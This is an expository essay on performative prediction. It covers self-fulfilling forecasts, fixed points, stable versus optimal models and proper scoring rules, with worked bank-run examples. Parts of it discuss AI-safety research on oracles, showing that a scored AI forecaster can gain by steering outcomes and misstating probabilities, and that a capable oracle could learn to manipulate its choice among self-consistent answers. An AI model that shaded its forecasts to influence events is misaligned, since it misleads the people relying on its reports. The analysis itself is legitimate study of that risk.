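# Performative prediction and self-fulfilling forecasts as a model of traders' incentives to influence outcomes

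## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and positions that pay on them

A performative prediction is one that, once announced or acted on, changes the probability of what it predicts. Forecasts of bank runs and elections can be performative, as can published price targets, but a forecast of an eclipse cannot. For most of the twentieth century, social scientists who wrote about such predictions asked whether anyone could get them right. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have since also asked about forecasters' incentives. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy, and whose forecast affects the event, can earn more either by predicting the event better or by making it easier to predict. A trader with money on an event she can affect seems to face much the same temptation.

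Suppose a forecaster announces in a newspaper the probability that a bank will suffer a run this year. Some depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this example with an AI system as the forecaster. Here, the forecaster is a person, and the newspaper pays her according to how well her probabilities match what happens.

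A trader holds 100 event contracts on the same bank run, which she bought for 60 cents each. An event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price, between 0 and 1 dollar, is a rough market estimate of the event's probability. The trader is also a well-known investor, and depositors listen when she says in public that the bank looks weak.

A position is a holding whose value depends on an event, and its size is the gain if the event happens minus the gain if it does not. She makes 40 dollars if the run happens and loses 60 if it does not, so her position is 40 − (−60) = 100. Her position would be 100 whatever price she paid, so raising the probability of a run from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 dollars to her expected profit. Someone who sold 100 contracts has a position of −100 and gains the same 5 dollars by lowering the probability from 0.65 to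 0.60. Contracts are the simplest way to acquire a position, but a shareholder in the bank also has one, and it is negative.

The forecaster's pay is harder to design, because a poorly chosen formula rewards exaggeration. If the newspaper fined her the distance between her forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for none), and she thought a run had probability 0.6, she would minimize her expected fine by announcing 1. A proper scoring rule avoids this by paying for forecasts in a way that makes honest reporting maximize the expected score, provided the forecast cannot affect the event. Let S(p, q) be the expected score from reporting p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the inequality is strict whenever p ≠ q.

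The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast: (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, with lower numbers better. Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² vanishes when she reports what she believes. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and her report can't change it as long as q is fixed. That condition fails in the bank example, because the depositors make q depend on p. Other proper rules, including the logarithmic score, depend on the same condition. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to whatever happened, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the negative of the loss used to train large language models.

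### The reaction function and its fixed points

Let the reaction function f(p) be the true probability of the event after the forecaster has announced p. For a comet's return, f is flat because announcements have no effect on it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives everyday examples in which f rises or falls. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it, so f rises. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and traffic builds up. Conversely, predicting a jam makes one less likely, so f falls.

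Writers usually call a prediction self-fulfilling if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. The mathematics also requires an exact sense, in which a self-fulfilling forecast is a fixed point of the reaction function, a number p with f(p) = p, so that the forecast is correct once announced. A reaction that is self-defeating in the usual sense can also have a fixed point. For example, suppose that after a forecast p of a traffic jam, the jam has probability 0.8 − 0.6p. The probability is 0.8 if the forecast is 0 and falls to 0.2 if the forecast is 1. A forecast of 0.5 is correct because it results in a probability of 0.5.

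Oesterheld and colleagues count a prediction as honest if it is a fixed point, where p = f(p), because readers can then use the announced number to plan. If the gap between p and f(p) could be anything, readers would learn nothing about the event from the announced number.

### From Morgenstern to Simon

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued in his habilitation thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument, any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it was meant to predict. Morgenstern thought that this set social events apart from natural ones.

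Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its popular name. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until its depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. By contrast, he notes, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Merton mainly used the idea to explain racial prejudice. White unionists excluded Black workers from their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few ways to earn a living except strikebreaking. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers.

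Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than the fixed point, because it requires the prophecy to be false at the outset and to become true through the behavior it provokes. In a footnote, he calls the opposite case, a prophecy that destroys itself, a "suicidal prophecy". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a handbook chapter of 2009, lists later rediscoveries under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". Merton also observes that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. This matters a good deal to anyone who pays forecasters by results, because a good track record is weak evidence that the forecaster foresaw events without influencing them.

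Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani replied formally to Morgenstern in 1954. Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to price forecasts. It distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace both answers to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a suitably bounded region to itself has a fixed point. If the reaction function, which maps a published prediction to the resulting outcome, is continuous, then some public prediction will come true.

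For a single probability, this can be seen on a graph of the resulting probability f(p) against the forecast p, with a diagonal line marking where the two are equal. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, by the intermediate value theorem. If the slope of f also stays within some bound smaller than 1, upward or downward, they meet exactly once. Steeper curves can meet the diagonal several times, as the bank-run curve of Oesterheld's group does.

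The theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a forecaster in the commodity market would have to know the whole reaction function, including how much suppliers will believe her. She may never learn all of this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

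Outcomes may also respond discontinuously to forecasts. Suppose a regulator steps in whenever the published probability of a run reaches 0.5, so that a run has probability 0.7 after any lower forecast and 0.2 after any forecast of 0.5 or more. No single announced probability is then correct. A forecaster who randomizes can still be right on average. If she announces just under 0.5 six times in ten and exactly 0.5 the other four, runs occur half the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that learning algorithms can efficiently find randomized forecasts that pass a chosen collection of accuracy tests, however abruptly outcomes respond to the forecasts. The influence of forecasts on outcomes therefore does not, in general, make accurate forecasting in this sense impossible.

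But accuracy in this sense is a low bar, as Perdomo acknowledges, because forecasts can match outcomes perfectly in the statistical sense and still explain none of their variation. For example, if every forecast came true, so that f(p) = p for every p, announcing 0.5 would be as correct as announcing 1 but much less useful.

### A reaction function with numbers

A reaction function simple enough to calculate with is

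f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p.

Suppose the event is the run on the bank, and its probability is 0.42 + 0.3p when the announced probability is p. The bank must already be in some trouble for the probabilities to be this high. Each ten-point increase in the announced probability makes the run three points more likely. The forecast matches the probability it produces when p = 0.42 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.60. This is the only fixed point because the slope is 0.3 everywhere.

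| Announced probability p | Probability afterwards f(p) | Gap f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | +0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.28 |

The curve covers only published forecasts. Its value of 0.42 is the probability of a run after the newspaper has declared a run impossible, which differs from the probability if it publishes nothing. Suppose that the probability with no published forecast is 0.50. A private prediction of 0.50 is then correct, but printing it would raise the probability to 0.57. A forecast of 0.60 is correct only if published, because publishing it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60. This is a simple case of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and it requires neither panic nor anyone acting in bad faith.

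### Having influence, being rewarded for it, and seeking it

A forecast can change an event even if the forecaster has no reason to change it, and she can have a reason to change it without trying to. Her effect on the event, her incentive and her intent therefore need separate evidence.

A forecast's influence depends on how the world responds to it. In the example, the slope of 0.3 measures that influence, and the slope is the same whether the newspaper pays the forecaster by the Brier score, pays her a flat salary or pays her nothing. Merton's rumor had enormous influence, although nobody in his story stood to profit from it.

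Whether a trader is rewarded for influence also depends on her payoff. Suppose the newspaper prints the forecast of the trader who holds 100 contracts. If she announces 0.80 instead of 0.60, the probability of a run rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and her expected profit rises by 6 dollars. A forecaster on a flat salary could make the same announcement, with the same effect on depositors, and earn nothing from it. Someone who holds 100 contracts on the return of a comet has as large a position as the trader but cannot influence the outcome. The 6-dollar gain gives the trader a position-induced incentive. An incentive to change an event is position-induced if it exists only because the person's payoff depends on that event. People also have other reasons to influence events. A journalist may want depositors to leave a weak bank because she thinks they deserve a warning, and she would have that reason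 even if she had no money at stake.

Whether a trader seeks influence depends on how she chooses what to do. She might talk down the bank because she is sincerely pessimistic about it, never think about the effect on her contracts, and still collect the 6 dollars. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the change in a forecaster's expected loss when she replaces one published prediction rule with another into two parts. Learning is the change due to how much better or worse the new rule fits the data as they were before the switch, and steering is the change due to the new rule shifting the data. Her pay reflects the sum of the two, so we can't tell from it whether she took steering into account when she chose the rule.

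Writers on AI safety have cared about the difference because of proposals to build oracles, AI systems that only answer questions or make predictions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that an oracle's influence is not a defect, since people consult it in order to be influenced by its answer. He sees the danger in letting the oracle choose among several self-consistent answers. If a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply, it may be that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced (0.8 only precariously). An oracle that must give one self-consistent number then has to choose among three futures for the company with no basis in the question for choosing, and a capable system could learn to manipulate whatever rule it uses to choose.

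That seems right about the startup, but it can't be the whole problem. In the bank example, only 0.60 is self-consistent, so a forecaster who must be self-consistent has no choice about what to report. A forecaster whom the newspaper pays by a scoring rule doesn't have to be self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions that damp the forecast's effect, as this one does, and have a single fixed point, but for which the rule pays more for some other report.

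## Performative stability and performative optimality

In the bank example, with reaction function f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, 0.60 is the only forecast that equals the resulting probability of a run. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier score is 0.675, which results in a run probability of 0.6225. Machine learning researchers call 0.60 performatively stable and 0.675 performatively optimal. The terms come from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who co-wrote it, later reused the title for their survey.

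### The distribution map

A newspaper that rates hundreds of banks would use a model rather than choose each forecast by hand. The model is a formula with adjustable parameters θ that turns facts about a bank into a probability. In ordinary supervised learning, the facts and outcomes come from one fixed distribution, and the modeler looks for the θ that does best on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of facts and outcomes that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. The reaction function f is the simplest case of such a map, with one event and one announced number.

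In causal inference, D(θ) is called an interventional distribution because it describes what would happen if someone set the parameters to θ. The basic framework also assumes that the public has no memory, so that deploying the same model in two years produces the same distribution in each. Depositors who stop believing the newspaper after a false alarm would violate this assumption.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a case z, for example the squared error of its forecast for one bank. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

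PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, once as the model under evaluation and once as a cause of the data. The decoupled performative risk separates the two roles:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The decoupled performative risk DPR(θ, θ′) is the expected loss of model θ′ on data drawn from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying θ. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so that θ′ = θ_PS minimizes DPR(θ_PS, θ′). Retraining on those data gives the same model back. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it minimizes the performative risk PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) over all θ. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, both definitions reduce to the ordinary best-fitting model.

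Because squared error is a proper scoring rule, a single announced number p is stable exactly when it is a fixed point from the previous section, with f(p) = p. A stable model, however, may give some banks the wrong probability, because a formula with few parameters may be unable to produce the right one for every bank. It is then only the best model of that form on the data it brings about.

### The biased coin

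Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the prediction itself. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The coin then lands heads with probability

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the bias the coin has when the model predicts 1/2, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Set μ = 0.07 and ε = 0.3, and take the case X = 1. A prediction of p = 1/2 + θ gives a probability of 0.57 + 0.3(p − 0.5), which is 0.42 + 0.3p, the reaction function of the bank run.

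For stability the prediction must match the probability it produces, so θ = μ + εθ. This gives

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.07/0.7 = 0.1,

and a forecast of 0.60.

To find the optimal parameter, recall that the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q) when the event has probability q. With q = 1/2 + μ + εθ, the first term is (θ − μ − εθ)² and the second is 1/4 − (μ + εθ)². Adding them and canceling gives

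PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.07/0.4 = 0.175.

The optimal forecast is therefore 0.675. It is too high by 0.0525, which adds 0.0028 to the expected squared error. But it also raises the probability of the run from 0.60 to 0.6225, further from even odds, which lowers q(1 − q) from 0.2400 to 0.2350. On net, the expected squared error falls from 0.2400 to 0.2378.

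That's a small improvement, but the gap between the two forecasts widens quickly as the reaction gets stronger. The coin example requires ε to be below 1/2 − μ, which is 0.43 here. As ε approaches that limit, the optimal forecast approaches 1, although the probability of a run is then only about 0.785 and the stable forecast only about 0.62. If the reaction is self-defeating, the optimal forecast is too low instead of too high. With ε = −0.3, the stable forecast is 0.554 and the optimal one is 0.544, because understating the probability of a run makes a run slightly more likely and so slightly easier to predict.

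### What it takes to check each claim

The decoupled risk shows why someone could verify that 0.60 is stable without knowing whether it is optimal. Each row below holds the data fixed and gives the expected squared error of three forecasts.

| Forecast the newspaper announced | Resulting probability of a run | Loss of 0.60 | Loss of 0.6225 | Loss of 0.675 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.2405 | 0.2456 |
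| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.2355 | 0.2350 | 0.2378 |

Stability is a comparison within one row. A newspaper that has always announced 0.60 can check it from its own archive by confirming that no other number fits the outcomes better. Optimality also depends on what would have happened under forecasts that the newspaper didn't make. Checking it means comparing the 0.2400 in the first row with the 0.2378 in the second, and the archive has no data for the second row because nobody ever published 0.675.

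The archive of a newspaper that had announced 0.675 would be misleading in a different way. The newspaper's statistician would see that 0.6225, and even 0.60, fits the record better than 0.675, so she would recommend a lower forecast. If the newspaper followed this advice every year, its forecast would drift down to 0.60 and its expected loss would rise from 0.2378 to 0.2400, even though each revision would look like an improvement when judged by the data already collected.

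Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) make the same point about certification in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Testing whether a model is stable only requires minimizing the loss on that model's own data, but certifying that it is optimal requires evaluating every alternative on the data that alternative would induce. They add that neither property implies the other, and that the optimal model is typically more desirable because it has the lowest risk. That may be right for the newspaper, but it's less clear for the depositors, since the optimal forecast makes a run 2.25 percentage points more likely than the stable one does and also overstates the danger.

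Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that each definition has a counterpart in game theory. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other side is doing. The modeler takes the data as they are and has no reason to change the model. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader commits to a move first, anticipating how the followers will respond.

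### When retraining converges

Suppose the newspaper starts at 0.50 and every year resets its forecast to the previous year's frequency of runs among banks like this one. With enough such banks, that frequency is f of the last forecast. The forecasts are then 0.50, 0.57, 0.591 and 0.597, and they keep approaching 0.60. Each year the distance to 0.60 is 0.3 times what it was the year before. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call the general procedure repeated risk minimization. In it, one deploys a model, finds the model with the lowest loss on the resulting data, deploys that one, and repeats.

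"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under one condition on the public's response and two on the loss. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, meaning that changing the parameters θ by a distance d moves the distribution by at most εd. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest total of probability mass times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. The loss must be β-smooth, meaning that its gradient in θ changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data. It must also be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upward by at least γ everywhere. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ.

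The proof compares two deployed models after one round of retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, this difference moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem the sequence converges to a single point. For one forecast under squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is that the absolute value of f's slope stays within a bound smaller than 1. The bank's slope of 0.3 satisfies this condition.

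Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that each condition is needed by giving a counterexample for dropping it. Without strong convexity, the loss can be linear in θ. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. If the current θ is positive, so is the outcome, and retraining sets the next θ to −1 and the one after that to 1. Unless it starts at exactly 0, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the outcome responds to the model. Without smoothness, a loss with a kink can also make retraining alternate forever between two values, again for any positive ε.

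If the response is too strong, retraining may not converge even with squared error. When the outcome is 1 + εθ and ε = 1, each retraining raises the forecast by 1 and there is no stable point. When ε > 1, the forecasts grow without bound in magnitude unless they start at the stable point. Probability forecasts cannot do this because they stay between 0 and 1, but they can cycle. If f(p) = 1 − p, a newspaper that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 and never reaches the stable forecast of 0.5.

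If the response to a forecast has a jump, it is not ε-sensitive for any ε. The regulator in the previous section creates such a jump by stepping in when the published forecast reaches 0.5, which cuts the probability of a run from 0.7 to 0.2. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0.7 and 0.2. No forecast is stable, but 0.5 is optimal, because its expected squared error is 0.25 and every other forecast has a higher one.

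Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using a public credit dataset with 18,357 people and ten features. Applicants could alter three of the features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when altering features was hard (small ε) and diverged when it was easy. Of the ε values they tried for retraining, only 0.01 was small enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem's threshold is exact for the worst case, so for a particular population retraining may well converge even when ε is above it.

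Modelers seldom retrain from scratch on complete data. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues proved that small gradient steps on one case at a time also lead to the stable point under the same conditions, and that γ/β is an exact threshold for gradient descent too. The learner can redeploy after every step or collect many cases first. In their experiments, redeploying after every step generally worked better when the performative effect was weak, and waiting did when it was strong.

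Beyond the threshold, no efficient algorithm is known for finding even an approximately stable model in general. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this problem is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin proportional to the precision required, which makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. For a single probability with a continuous reaction function f, one can approximate a stable forecast by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half in which f(p) − p changes sign.

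### How far apart the two points can be

If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L times any change in the data, then every stable point and every optimal point satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues take this to mean that retraining, when it converges, comes close to minimizing the performative risk. For the bank forecast, L = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound is 0.3, while the actual gap between 0.60 and 0.675 is 0.075. The bound goes to zero as the response weakens, and a forecaster with almost no influence loses almost nothing by ignoring that influence.

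When the response is strong, the bound rules out very little, even where retraining converges. Suppose the bank's reaction function is f(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p. The slope is still below 1 and the stable forecast is still 0.60, with an expected loss of 0.24. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run is 0.92 and the expected loss is only 0.08. The bound is now 0.8, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. With θ = p − 1/2, the performative risk is 1/4 − 0.04θ − 0.6θ², a curve that bends downward and is lowest at p = 1. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the performative risk can bend downward even when all the conditions for convergence hold. This is one reason why optimal models are harder to find than stable ones.

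The stable and optimal points can also coincide when the forecast substantially affects the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a service that predicts how long a trip will take from whether it is raining. A forecast of a slow trip keeps drivers away and makes the trip faster. In their formula, rain and the forecast together fix the duration exactly, so a forecast that comes true has zero error and no other forecast can do better. The two points would still coincide if the trip also had random delays, as long as the forecast did not affect how variable they were. Under squared error, the expected loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome, so the forecast could reduce the loss only by closing the gap.

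For an event that either happens or doesn't, the variance is q(1 − q), where q is the event's probability. A forecaster who shifts the probability therefore also changes how hard the event is to predict, unless she moves it from q to 1 − q. This is why the bank forecaster can gain by leaving the fixed point and the trip forecaster cannot.

### Stability without conditions on the response

The convergence theorem does not cover many ordinary institutions, because people often act on a forecast only when it crosses a threshold. Schools, for instance, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff. Two more recent results require no condition on how people respond to the forecast, but the forecaster must be allowed to randomize.

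Perdomo (2025) studies forecasts that pass a chosen collection of accuracy tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) of the facts x and the forecast p, and a forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. For example, a test might compare the average outcome with the average forecast among weak banks with forecasts near 0.6. For yes-or-no events under squared error, Perdomo proves that a forecaster who passes tests built from a set of rival models is also stable with respect to those rivals, since none of them would have had a lower loss on the data her forecasts brought about. The result assumes that forecasts can change the outcomes but not the facts x, so it would not cover a bank that rearranged its balance sheet to get a better rating.

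He then shows that such a forecaster may be of little use. Suppose a forecast of p makes an event's probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it can come as close as she likes to passing every test that is continuous in p. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, which is about the worst possible here, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of 0.01.

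Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But in his example, predictions of 0 and 1 are equally good by squared error, though one makes the event nearly impossible and the other makes it nearly certain. If the event were a bank run, the choice between them would matter a great deal to other people but wouldn't affect the forecaster's score.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend stability to models that change the facts as well as the outcomes. They study online algorithms, which update a model after each new case. The regret of such an algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same sequence of cases. They prove that picking uniformly at random from the models the algorithm produces over T rounds gives a forecaster that is stable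 to within the average regret per round, in expectation over the data. That average goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than T.

The argument assumes nothing about how people respond to the models. Guarantees on regret hold even against an adversary who sees the current model before choosing the next case, so they also hold when the next case is the public's reaction to that model. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm with low regret. It covers familiar procedures, including gradient descent and retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch. Farina and Perdomo also avoid the hardness result, which concerns single models, by using a mixture of models. They extend the argument to several forecasters whose models jointly shape the data, and to a public that reacts to the whole history of past models.

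A forecaster with low regret could still have done much better, because regret compares her only with models judged on the cases that her own forecasts helped to produce. Stability is defined by the same comparison. Suppose the newspaper announces the frequency of runs over all past years. With the regulator who steps in at 0.5, the forecast approaches 0.5, because runs are common when the forecast is below 0.5 and rare otherwise. Its expected loss approaches 0.25, the lowest achievable. With the reaction function 0.12 + 0.8p, the same rule leads to a forecast of 0.60 and a loss of 0.24, three times the loss from announcing that a run is certain. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the distribution map would make stable points optimal as well.

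## What a scored forecaster gains by shifting the outcome

With the reaction function 0.42 + 0.3p, the newspaper's forecaster gains a little by overstating the danger to the bank. If depositors respond more strongly, she may do best to announce that a run is certain when it isn't. Suppose the reaction function is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The only self-consistent forecast is still 0.60. As before, her expected squared error is

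(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the square of her inaccuracy, and the second is the uncertainty of the event, which is highest at even odds.

| Forecast p | Resulting probability f(p) | Squared inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
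| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If she raises her forecast from 0.60 to 1, the uncertainty falls by 0.08 and the squared inaccuracy rises by only 0.04. For any forecast p in this example, the two terms add up to 0.30 − 0.1p, so every ten points she adds lower her expected loss by 0.01. Her best report is therefore 1, although the probability of a run is then 0.8.

To see where the gain comes from, count her score as the negative of her squared error, so that higher is better. When she raises p slightly, her expected score changes at the rate

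2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first part is what she gains by predicting better, with the probability of the run held fixed. The second part is the influence term, which is what she gains by changing that probability. At an honest forecast the first part is zero, so only the influence term can give her a reason to depart from honesty. At 0.60 it equals 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

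The influence term is zero if the forecast has no effect or if p is exactly one half. Otherwise, when higher forecasts make the run more likely, the term leads her to overstate the danger if her honest forecast is above one half and understate it if her honest forecast is below.

### Why honest forecasts are rarely optimal

Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive to influence the outcome. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast p. For the negative of the squared error, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at one half and 0 at either end. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a known theorem that a scoring rule is strictly proper only if G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. Some correct forecasts must therefore have higher expected scores than others. A proper rule with a flat G would give incorrect forecasts the same expected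 score as correct ones, so the forecaster would have no reason to be honest even about events she can't influence, such as the return of a comet.

In general, the influence term is f′(p)G′(p), and the reward for predicting better is G″(p)(f(p) − p). The curvature G″ penalizes misreporting, but it also prevents G′ from being zero everywhere.

This explains why a forecaster may want to misreport even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose every forecast is self-consistent, so that f(p) = p. She then picks whichever has the highest G. If depositors are slightly less responsive, so that f(p) = 0.99p + 0.006, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.60. But the expected score of every other forecast has barely changed, so she still does better with a forecast far from 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues use this argument to prove their result for every strictly proper rule.

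They also show that such cases are typical. If one draws a smooth reaction function at random from a family in which its values and slopes vary continuously, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal. Such a forecast could be both only if the influence term happened to be zero exactly where the reaction function crosses the diagonal.

The theorem assumes that forecasts have some influence on the outcome, because a flat reaction function has probability zero in a family with continuously varying slopes. It therefore doesn't apply to forecasts that can't affect the outcome, such as those of comets. It also excludes forecasts of exactly 0 and 1. If forecasting a bank run with probability 1 made the run certain, that forecast would be honest and have an expected loss of zero, which no other forecast could beat.

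### How inaccurate the best report can be

For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L|p − 1/2|,

where L is the largest slope of the reaction function, upward or downward. With the slope of 0.3, the best report was 0.675 and the resulting probability 0.6225. The gap is 0.0525, which is exactly 0.3 × 0.175.

Since p is at most 0.5 away from one half, the inaccuracy cannot exceed L/2. For straight-line reaction functions with slopes up to 0.5, some forecaster reaches this limit. Suppose f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is 0.875, but the best-scoring forecast is 1, which makes the probability 0.9. A forecaster can thus be ten percentage points off even if the event's probability moves by only two points for every ten-point change in her forecast. For slopes steeper than 0.5, the worst case is milder because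 the probability ends up closer to the forecast.

The logarithmic score produces smaller errors. Oesterheld's group shows that the inaccuracy under this score is at most about 0.22L, instead of 0.5L. The forecaster whose reaction function is 0.3 + 0.5p would announce about 0.82, and the run would have probability 0.71. She would never announce 1, because her penalty would be infinite if the run didn't happen.

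Forecasts often cover more than two outcomes, so Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasters who assign probabilities to five. For each simulated world, they randomly chose five probability distributions, each giving the true probabilities if the forecaster announced a particular outcome as certain. If she spread her forecast across several outcomes, the true distribution was the average of the five, weighted by the probabilities she reported. The researchers generated 1,000 worlds and searched each for the report with the highest expected quadratic score. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

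The best report was on average 0.100 away from the true distribution and 0.152 away from the self-consistent forecast. These are Euclidean distances between lists of five probabilities. A forecaster who overstates the probability of one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven is about 0.1 away from the truth. The distance from the true distribution was below 0.042 in a quarter of the worlds and above 0.138 in another quarter.

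The forecaster's inaccuracy correlated only moderately with the strength of her influence (0.31), and somewhat more with the self-consistent forecast's distance from equal odds on all five outcomes (0.41). This fits the formula for two outcomes, where the influence term grows with the distance from one half.

The simulation shows that large errors don't require a specially constructed reaction function. These averages don't estimate how inaccurate real forecasters would be, because few have as much influence as the simulated ones, who can replace the true distribution with an unrelated one by switching from announcing one outcome as certain to announcing another.

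### A repair for two outcomes

The formula for the influence term suggests a way to reduce it. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two parts of the derivative cancel, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

A scoring rule with a small ratio G′/G″ would therefore keep her forecast close to the true probability. For the Brier score, the ratio is p − 1/2. For an exponential function, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, it is 1/K at every p, so a large enough K makes it as small as we like. If the slope is 0.5 and K is 50, the forecaster announces 0.62 and the run has probability 0.61.

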